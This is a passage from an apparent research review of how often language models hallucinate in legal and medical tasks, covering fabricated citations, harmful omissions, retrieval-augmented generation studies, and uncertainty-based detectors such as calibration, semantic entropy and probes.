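Counting hallucinations is easier in law, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations in two case-law databases, and counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or the name didn't match the reference.

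The GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. By mid-2024 the rate had fallen to 1.23% with GPT-4o, but it rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also put more citations in each document. If a brief has ten citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented citation is about 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. These figures are minimums because the count excludes real cases cited for points they don't support.

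GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, even though the real cases it cited were less famous. The real cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of more than 500 citations by other decisions, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. These results don't clearly support the singleton argument, by which a model should invent more citations when it cites less famous cases. Part of the explanation may be that an invented case has no citation count. If GPT-3.5 produced an invented case in place of an obscure real one, the error added to its hallucination rate but was left out of the median. GPT-4o had probably also learned more case law.

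The increase with GPT-5.1 is harder to explain by gaps in knowledge, since there is no obvious reason why a later model would have more of them. It could come from a greater tendency to answer or from a change in how the model drafts documents. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't cover models released since.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested more directly whether models indicate when an authority is missing. Each of its 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, and asked which of five holdings (legal conclusions) the court attributed to that case. The sixth option was that none of them fitted. This was the correct answer to 1,670 questions, in which Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

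The six general language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, although the correct answer was absent. They made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct holding, less than 8% of the time. A lack of legal knowledge doesn't fully explain why the models chose holdings when none was correct. The strongest models often did so too, even though they could pick the right holding about three times in four when given only the case's citation, without the passage.

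These were mostly inexpensive models with their reasoning at or near its lowest setting, so stronger ones might do better. Still, the result resembles what *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found for unanswerable general questions. A tendency to answer when the material doesn't contain the answer is the best candidate so far for a shared cause of hallucination in legal applications and ordinary chat. Med-HALT tests for the same failure in medicine with questions whose options are all wrong.

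### Harm without a false statement

A system can also cause harm without stating anything false. The benchmark *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Specialists judged which actions would help or harm each patient, and the researchers compared these judgments with the recommendations of 31 models. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. More than three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed.

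Many of those answers contain no factual errors. For example, a model may correctly explain a patient's headache medication but not mention that the symptoms call for an urgent scan. A system with a hallucination rate of zero could therefore still cause serious harm.

The UC Davis physicians reported similar omissions. One draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, an omission that received the highest severity rating. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. In law, the answer about the Department of Veterans Affairs is dangerous mainly because it leaves out the exception for federal agencies, so a reader might believe the deadline has already passed and not appeal.

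Omissions complicate the advice to abstain when in doubt. A chatbot that says it doesn't know a birthday does the user little harm, because the user can look elsewhere. But if an AI scribe is unsure whether it heard "methotrexate" and leaves the line out, it replaces a possible hallucination with an omission, and the reader of the note won't know that anything is missing. For its caution to help the doctor, it would have to write something like "drug name unclear". In legal advice, Taranukhin and Shwartz similarly count a blanket refusal as a failure when the system could have given part of the answer and asked what kind of party the opponent was.

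### What counts as right, and who can tell

Each domain also has its own standard for a correct answer. A chatbot's closed-book answer must be factually correct, while a scribe's note or a chart summary must match its source. Legal answers must meet the most conditions. Taranukhin and Shwartz require that a source exist, support the claim, be in force on the relevant date, apply in the right jurisdiction and have as much authority as the answer implies. For example, a claim about appeal deadlines can be correct only in some courts.

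The choice of standard also affects comparisons with people. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports on a study of 100 hospital stays in which reviewers compared discharge narratives by physicians and by a language model. The model's narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. The researchers suggest that some physicians may have added new information that the earlier notes did not contain, an explanation that doesn't apply to a model working only from the notes.

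Whether anyone catches an error depends on who reads it. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug usually can't tell a right dose from a wrong one. A physician who has just seen the patient is much better placed to notice that a draft wrongly mentions diabetes. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but people who represent themselves in court often have no subscription to a commercial legal database, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent cases.

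The physician's advantage in spotting errors also fades quickly. In the UC Davis pilot, a draft listed a history of osteoporosis without any evidence, and the doctor who had seen the patient recognised the mistake. If it had stayed in the chart, a colleague reading it a year later would have seen an ordinary entry in an older patient's history.

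## How much does retrieval help, and does the benefit carry over?

When a model lacks a fact, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply it by searching a collection of documents and placing the passages it finds in the context. This turns a closed-book question into a grounded one. It should help most with rare drugs and obscure court orders, which may appear only once in the training data or not at all. But models also make errors when the source is in the context, so the benefit depends on whether the search finds the right passages and whether the model uses them.

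### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a patient asks whether poison ivy is contagious. A good answer needs two facts. Touching someone else's rash does not spread it, but the plant oil that causes the rash can pass from clothing, tools or a dog's fur to another person's skin. A basic RAG system answers in six steps, any of which can fail.

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, known as chunks. A bad cut can leave "the rash is not contagious" in one chunk and the warning about clothing in the next. If the collection lacks the warning altogether, no later step can supply it.
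2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. It later does the same with the question. A passage can be close in subject and still be useless, for example if it describes the plant's leaves.
3. Software scores each chunk by its similarity to the question. A common score is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Some systems count shared keywords instead, and so can miss a passage that uses different words.
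4. The software ranks the chunks and keeps the top few. If the limit is 16, a necessary passage in 17th place never reaches the model, while a higher limit lets in more irrelevant text.
5. The software puts the chosen passages into the context with the question and some instructions. Irrelevant text can now distract the model from something it could have recalled correctly.
6. The model writes an answer and cites the passages. It can overlook the best one, cite one that does not support the sentence, or add a reference that the search never returned.

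Much of the trouble comes from the third step. In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, one for how much a text concerns poison ivy and one for how much it concerns rashes. The question might be (0.8, 0.6). A passage about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, would be (1, 0) and score 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. A passage explaining that plant oils on clothing cause rashes, without naming any plant, would be (0, 1) and score 0.6. The comic-book passage ranks higher, although only the other passage contains part of the answer.

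Real vectors are far longer and their numbers don't have such clear meanings, but the mix-up does happen. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for this same question that returned passages about the comic-book character. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, used some of that material in its answer.

### What experts found at each stage

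That example comes from an unusually detailed study of where medical RAG goes wrong. Kim, Sohn and colleagues used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation platform and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered them with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The system searched PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and gave the models the top 16 passages. The researchers chose this set-up after surveying 35 published medical RAG studies, so it represents common practice.

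To judge every stage by the same standard, they listed the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain, 1,924 in all. Nine medical students compared each passage with each required fact for its question and traced the answers' references back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows then judged whether the answers were true and complete, without knowing which model had written each answer or whether the model had used retrieval. Altogether, the experts made 80,482 judgments.

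The search performed poorly. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any required fact, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved did. The passages covered 53.6% of the required facts for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam questions. An exam question typically describes symptoms, and the passage that settles the diagnosis may not resemble that description.

The models then lost some of what the search had found.

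| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that did not come from the search | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, without → with retrieval | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Change in required facts covered | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |

The researchers looked up a sample of the references that had not come from the search, and could not verify the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's. So a model can fabricate a reference even with 16 real ones in its context.

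The paper reports that conventional RAG reduced factuality by up to 6.0 percentage points and completeness by up to 5.3. The first figure is the drop in GPT-4o's error-free answers (12 fewer out of 200), and the second is the drop in the share of required facts that Llama covered. Experts agreed only moderately on factuality (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The study is therefore good evidence that this common set-up did not help, but weaker evidence for the size of any harm.

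The judgments also show that the losses occurred when the search missed a required fact. In those cases, Llama included the fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. GPT-4o's figure fell only from 58.1% to 56.4%. When the search found the fact and the model cited it, Llama included the fact more often than without retrieval, by 5.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 3.1. These gains are less convincing than the losses, because a model is more likely to cite a source for a fact that its answer includes. The comparison for missed facts doesn't have that problem, since the search came before the answer.

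Llama's statements were true more often when they cited a relevant passage (94.0%) than when they cited an irrelevant one (85.3%). In one example of an irrelevant citation, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. A reader who followed the link would find the same drug and dose, but the study had used 400 mg to measure how the body processes ibuprofen and had not examined which dose is safe.

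### Better queries and a filter

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried a fix for each weakness. To improve the search, they had the model answer from memory first and used its reasoning as the search query. This turns an exam question that only lists symptoms into a query that names possible diseases. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the students' judgments to decide whether a passage contained evidence needed to answer the question. This filter examined the top 256 passages and passed at most 32 to the model. If it rejected them all, the model answered without retrieved passages.

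They tested the result on nine models, with questions they had not used to design it. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on five medical exam benchmarks and on the clinical challenges from the medical journal JAMA.

| Model | Exams: no retrieval | Basic RAG | Improved RAG | JAMA: no retrieval | Basic RAG | Improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
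| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

The improved version beat basic RAG for all nine models. Both changes contributed. On the exams, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.8% with the filter alone and 58.7% with the rewritten query alone. But GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that were best without retrieval, were still about a point worse with the improved version than with no retrieval.

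The likely reason is that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so retrieved passages add little, and a misleading one can still make the answer worse. These benchmarks hardly test the material a hospital would most want to retrieve, such as last month's guideline, a local protocol or the patient's own record. GPT-5.4 did worse with retrieval on JAMA cases, but that doesn't justify letting it answer from memory about a drug approved after its training ended.

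Retrieval also helped with real hospital records. The researchers gave the two Llama models the notes from 2,019 dermatology consultations, without the section that states the diagnosis. Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with basic RAG and 54.7% with the improved version. The larger Llama gained 5.3 percentage points from the improved version and almost nothing from the basic one.

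All these results measure accuracy, which can rise without a drop in fabrications. Experts checked Llama-3.1-8B's individual statements on only 45 JAMA cases. They judged 88.8% true without retrieval, 87.4% with basic RAG and 91.1% with the improved version. The sample was too small to tell the two RAG versions apart. More than a third of the passages the improved version cited were still irrelevant. Clinicians also reviewed 40 of the dermatology cases and found that Llama missed a severe or urgent diagnosis six times under each of the three conditions.

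When a search is based on the model's own reasoning, a wrong first guess can skew the results. In one child's case, the initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. A doctor reading the answer would have seen a wrong diagnosis with references that looked relevant.

### Why clinical comparisons disagree

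Other clinical studies have reached both better and worse results. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of each. Wada and colleagues asked a locally run model about contrast media, the substances that make organs easier to see on a scan, and retrieval eliminated its hallucinations. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three commercial models about antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Retrieval left one model's accuracy about the same and made the other two less accurate.

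Both subjects are narrow, so a narrow subject is evidently not enough for retrieval to succeed. But the two results don't strictly conflict, since one is a count of hallucinations and the other is a measure of accuracy. A system that starts omitting information instead of making it up could hallucinate less but score lower on accuracy.

The comparison can also favour retrieval for reasons largely unrelated to searching. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions of the kind patients ask after surgery. The RAG system searched about 360 pages of patient-education material, split into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens with a 128-token overlap. It scored 91.3%, against 68% for the unmodified model.

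The gap is 35 questions, but 50 of the 150 questions described emergencies or had nothing to do with surgery, and the right response was to send the patient for help or to decline. The unmodified model received only the question, whereas the RAG version also received safety instructions. The researchers had already used the same 50 questions to tune the system. On the clinical questions within the system's scope, RAG alone did not significantly beat the unmodified model, although RAG combined with fine-tuning did. The safety instructions could therefore explain much of the gap.

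The reference answers and the searchable documents also came from the same sources. This makes the study a reasonable test of retrieval when the collection contains the answer, but a hospital can't assume its own collection will match its patients' questions so well.

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much that match matters. In the study, 25 models answered 104 multiple-choice questions. Their average accuracy was 67% from memory and 69% after one round of searching Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. It was 75% with a system that searched for evidence on each answer option separately and condensed the findings into a report.

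A radiologist then judged only 48 of the 104 reports relevant. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 81% on the questions with relevant reports, and the published averages imply that it rose from about 66% to 70% on the other 56. So most of the benefit came from the first group. The radiologist rejected any report with off-topic content, so some rejected reports may have contained useful evidence. Since GPT-4o-mini compiled the reports, the smaller models may have gained from its reasoning as well as from the sources.

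Even with a relevant report in the context, the models still got about one question in five wrong. The strongest models again gained little. OpenAI's o3 went from 86% to 88% correct, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell RAG systems that search statutes and case law, and some vendors marketed theirs as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a preregistered study cited by Demir, is the best-known test of that claim. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study. Retrieval probably accounts for some of the difference, but the gap does not measure its effect because the figures come from separate studies.

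*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the accuracy of commercial tools, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 66% for the best standard RAG system from earlier research.

In this report's terms, Westlaw AI's typical error was a hallucination, while Lexis+ AI's was an omission. Westlaw found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it reported that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the state code. Lexis gave fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws. Westlaw's 300-character query limit may have lowered its score, because the researchers had to leave out the background that they gave the other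 systems.

A research system called STARA did much better, at 83%. It keeps the hierarchy of the legal code and attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage. A language model then examines every provision that passes a keyword filter, rather than only the passages that look most similar to the question. Some of the researchers had built STARA. They raised its score to 92% after finding laws that the government's survey had missed, but they did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so only the 83% is comparable with those tools' scores.

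The most recent evidence on hallucination rates comes from research systems. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods, BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. They asked questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and, in French, about a national civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

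| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both laws, while GPT-4 did better with embeddings on both. Llama did better with keywords on one law and with embeddings on the other. A search method that reduces hallucination for one model can increase it for the next model from the same company, so developers have to retest the whole system when they upgrade the model.

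The exact rates need caution because two measures that Das and colleagues report are inconsistent. The table gives the share of answers containing a claim that the evidence either contradicts or doesn't support. The share containing a contradicted claim should therefore never be higher, yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the 8.3% in the table. The two counts can't come from the same check, and small differences between systems may mean little.

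Lawyers who use such tools describe errors that can occur even when the link to a cited source works. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reports that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite real cases for principles that the cases do not contain. The defender gives the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and getting a plausible answer, but the cited case didn't say what the assistant claimed. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user supplies, and found problems in 66% of the answers. These problems included missed legal nuance as well as hallucinations. The tool searched only a small set of relevant briefs, so irrelevant documents are unlikely to explain the result.

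Court records contain the same kind of error. Demir cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Searching a database of real cases makes it easier to avoid citing invented ones, but a model can still misread the cases it finds.

### The claim of 30–50% fewer hallucinations

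Although this record is mixed, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a systematic review of 44 studies, 18 of them on RAG, reports that RAG reduces hallucinations by 30–50%.

The 30–50% range has a weak basis. Basu and Huynh did no meta-analysis because the studies differed too much, and the main text does not identify the studies behind either figure. The abstract applies the range to hallucinations, but the results section applies it to "factual errors" in medical question answering. The abstract also reports up to 95% fewer hallucinations with human review, but the results section gives 85–95% as the accuracy of such systems, not as a reduction in hallucinations.

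Reductions of 30–50% do occur. Yuan and colleagues mention a public-health system by Xu and colleagues that cut hallucinations by more than 40%. But the range is no guide to what a new system will achieve. In the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o's answers containing a factual error rose from 32% without retrieval to 38% with conventional RAG, whereas a 30–50% reduction would have lowered it to 16–22%.

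Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, decided against pooling results. Of the 21 sources they kept from 2,051 records, only five were empirical, and two of those tested RAG. One reported that a urology system gave better answers than its baseline in 88.5% of cases. The other reported a 43.8% improvement in factual accuracy for models that interpret medical images. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would not be meaningful.

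Heydari and Alavi also separated evidence from opinion more carefully than Basu and Huynh, who write that a 2024 article by Gadiko "demonstrated" that RAG reduces one kind of hallucination. Heydari and Alavi classify the same article as a theoretical or opinion paper that proposes RAG, and they did not use such papers to judge whether a method works. They conclude only that RAG may reduce unsupported output, depending on how relevant, complete and current the retrieved evidence is.

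### What has to be in place

The other studies fit the condition about evidence. STARA's advantage came largely from preparing the legal code so that a provision was retrieved with its definitions and exceptions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that only their combined collection helped both Llama models on every type of question. When the system searched Wikipedia alone, or textbooks and guidelines alone, accuracy on the JAMA cases fell. A collection must also be free of false documents, such as the two fake papers on bixonimania.

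Even when the collection is complete, the retrieved passages may not be sufficient. A passage stating that a poison ivy rash is not contagious is relevant and true, but someone who read only that might borrow the patient's gardening gloves, which can still carry the plant's oil and cause a rash. Counting relevant passages can therefore overstate how well a system retrieves. The share of required facts that reach the context is a better measure, although someone must first list those facts.

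When the retrieved passages are insufficient, a system must either abstain or answer from parametric knowledge, the model's memory of its training. Kim, Sohn and colleagues cite work by Joren and colleagues showing that models with insufficient context often answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Kim, Sohn and colleagues' own improved system lets the model answer from memory when the filter rejects every passage. This makes sense on an exam, where a blank answer earns no points, but a doctor who believes the tool looks things up needs to know when an answer came from memory.

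A prompt can include an instruction to warn the user when the retrieved text is insufficient. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) set up a test of whether retrieval from HIV guidelines can make up for a model's small size. Their prompt instructs the model to "say so and answer using best medical judgment" if the excerpts are not sufficient. If the model follows this instruction, the doctor can see which answers lack a source, but those answers still come from the model's memory. The instruction also works only if the model detects that the excerpts are insufficient, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found that models often answer questions that can't be answered from the supplied text.

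*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with refusal built into the software. The system uses Llama 3.1 8B and answers from memory only if the model rates its answer highly enough. Otherwise it searches trusted sites on the subject, then the open web, and discards irrelevant pages. If the evidence still doesn't support an answer, it apologizes instead of answering (see the section on claim-level verification for this check). Another model judged this system's answers better than the unaided model's in up to 83.7% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark.

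It still tended to answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true. Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on false-premise legal questions written by legal experts. Retrieval may be badly suited to such questions. If someone asks why a law requires something it doesn't, the search will return passages about that law, but probably none stating that the requirement doesn't exist. The urology system that Heydari and Alavi describe did refuse to answer about "Aadhises", a disease its testers had made up. But a made-up name is easier to catch than a false assumption about a real thing, because the search finds nothing that matches.

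An ambient scribe has little need for retrieval, since the transcript of the visit is already in its context. For a chart summariser, software often has to choose which notes from a long chart to put in the context, as it did for the Epic summariser. The systems in the clinical RAG comparisons above searched medical literature and guidelines rather than a patient's own notes, so their accuracy gains don't show how well software chooses notes from a chart. The method of Kim, Sohn and colleagues would transfer more readily than their numbers. A hospital could have doctors list the facts that a summary of a given chart must contain, then count how many of them appear in the notes given to the model.

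## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal a fabrication?

A system that answers from a model's memory when its search fails needs a way to separate facts the model learned from guesses. If software could measure the model's uncertainty, it could search again for the uncertain answers and withhold those that stayed uncertain. Researchers have tried asking the model how confident it is, asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, and reading the model's internal activations with a small classifier called a probe. None of these methods checks the answer against external facts or a patient's chart, so they can expose a fabrication only when the model is measurably uncertain about it.

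### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is a number the model gives when asked. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 for each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

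ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. Suppose a model is 95% confident in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 70% confident in 40 others, of which 28 (70%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, 0.060, although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 answered more questions correctly. Gemini was right 90.4% of the time but overconfident, with an error of 0.094, and GPT-4o had the highest error, 0.127. The six models' average error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for medicine would leave out large differences between subjects.

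An ECE of 0.10 can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has this ECE, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that it means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. Even a perfect ECE of zero may not help identify errors. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Catching fabrications requires discrimination, meaning lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend that researchers prioritize discrimination over calibration.

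A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. When Kim and colleagues asked models for an answer and a percentage together, the models gave high percentages to wrong answers and near-zero percentages only when they declined to answer, so the percentage added little information to the text of the answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test on 500 medical questions in which confidence hardly changed when clinically important information was missing, and confident errors rose substantially.

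A model's token probabilities are a somewhat better signal than its stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that the probability of the chosen answer was better calibrated for every model. But each exam answer is a single letter, while the probability of a free-text answer is split among its many possible wordings.

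### Semantic entropy

Checking whether repeated answers agree, often called self-consistency, has the same difficulty with wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. The method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, semantic entropy, therefore measures how much the meanings vary:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. A further answer at a low temperature serves as the one to be judged.
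2. Have a language model judge whether one answer implies another, given the question, and whether the reverse also holds. If both do, the two answers have the same meaning.
3. Put each answer in an existing group if it has the same meaning as that group's first member. Otherwise start a new group.
4. Estimate the probability p_i of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling so that the groups sum to one. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in the group instead.
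5. Calculate the entropy, and flag the question if it exceeds a chosen threshold:

SE = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times for Adam Kalai's birthday, said 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. Using the shares as probabilities,

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Ten answers of "3 July", the wrong date, would give 0, the same as ten correct answers, so the score can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

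Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, and a probe scored about the same. The result varied little between models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

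All of those question-answering tests were closed-book. Some of the test sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The best-known tests of semantic entropy therefore provide little evidence about how well it works on grounded tasks.

The grouping step can also fail. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The software treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* adds that the groups can depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. The paper's alternative method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, but it too is designed for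 short answers.

Stable errors, which a model repeats across samples, are the more serious limitation. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes that agreement between samples from one model "supplies no independent witness". *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had only slightly higher semantic entropy than right ones (AUROC 0.58).

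### A re-test of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published detection methods on errors of different stability, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They first sorted the models' wrong answers by whether any rephrasing of the question produced the right one. They then gave each method only the original question. The table averages the results of the seven methods that rely on uncertainty.

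| | Persistent confident errors | Errors that rephrasing can fix | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, with answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with "I don't know" also allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Allowing "I don't know" in the sorting had cut persistent confident errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and detectors missed half of those that remained. The option had removed the errors where the model could be brought to voice doubt, so the remaining ones had the least doubt to detect. It did not make detection itself harder, since the methods saw the same questions either way.

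The fall to 4% also overstates how readily the models answer "I don't know", because a single such answer, under any of the rewordings and settings, removed a question from the group. A user who asks once, in ordinary words, may still get a confident wrong answer.

For the same reason, Kim and colleagues judge the detectors too harshly in one respect. They count it as a failure when a detector gives a high score to a response that expresses uncertainty, because admitting ignorance is not hallucinating. But nearly all the questions in that column of the second row had produced no such admission under answer-only instructions. A user would want a detector to flag the original wrong answers to those questions.

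Results varied widely between methods. The standard deviation around the 50.4% average is 33.5 percentage points, so some detectors caught most of the remaining errors and others caught very few. The correction rates are calculated only over the errors a method flagged, so the share of all errors corrected is even lower.

Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, compared with 2–4% for methods based on uncertainty. This makes sense if the model doesn't know the right answer. But 20% is low for methods meant to supply missing facts, and they did better on errors that rephrasing could have fixed. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed, which was also the problem in much of the medical retrieval.

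Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models should word each answer according to their internal uncertainty, so that uncertain answers are hedged rather than withheld. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, and that models' awareness of what they don't know may be inherently hard to improve. Hedging would keep some useful guesses that abstention discards. It would not help when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because there would be no measured uncertainty to express.

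### Probes and what they learn

Probes are meant to detect uncertainty that doesn't show in a model's output. Researchers record the model's activations while it answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a classifier, often a simple logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations. On the TruthfulQA misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58, probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Kim and colleagues' re-test also found that methods using internal signals detected persistent errors better than those using wording or agreement between samples, though only four methods were in that group.

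A classifier can learn anything that happens to correlate with the label. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading detector for systems that answer from supplied text. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on that text with how much its stored knowledge changes the result. Across the three tasks in RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 for LLaMA-2 7B, but it did much worse within each task.

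| RAGTruth task | Responses with a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Turning structured data into text | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | | 0.73 |

The overall score is higher than the score on any single task because error rates differ so much between tasks. A detector can score well overall just by identifying the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with a rule that ignores what the answers say and flags all data-to-text responses and no others. It scored 0.71.

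They then tested the detectors on new material. ReDeEP and four kinds of probe had scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole. With the same training or settings, these detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on questions from SQuAD, which is close to chance. Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth was little better, with a logistic regression trained on one task scoring between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two.

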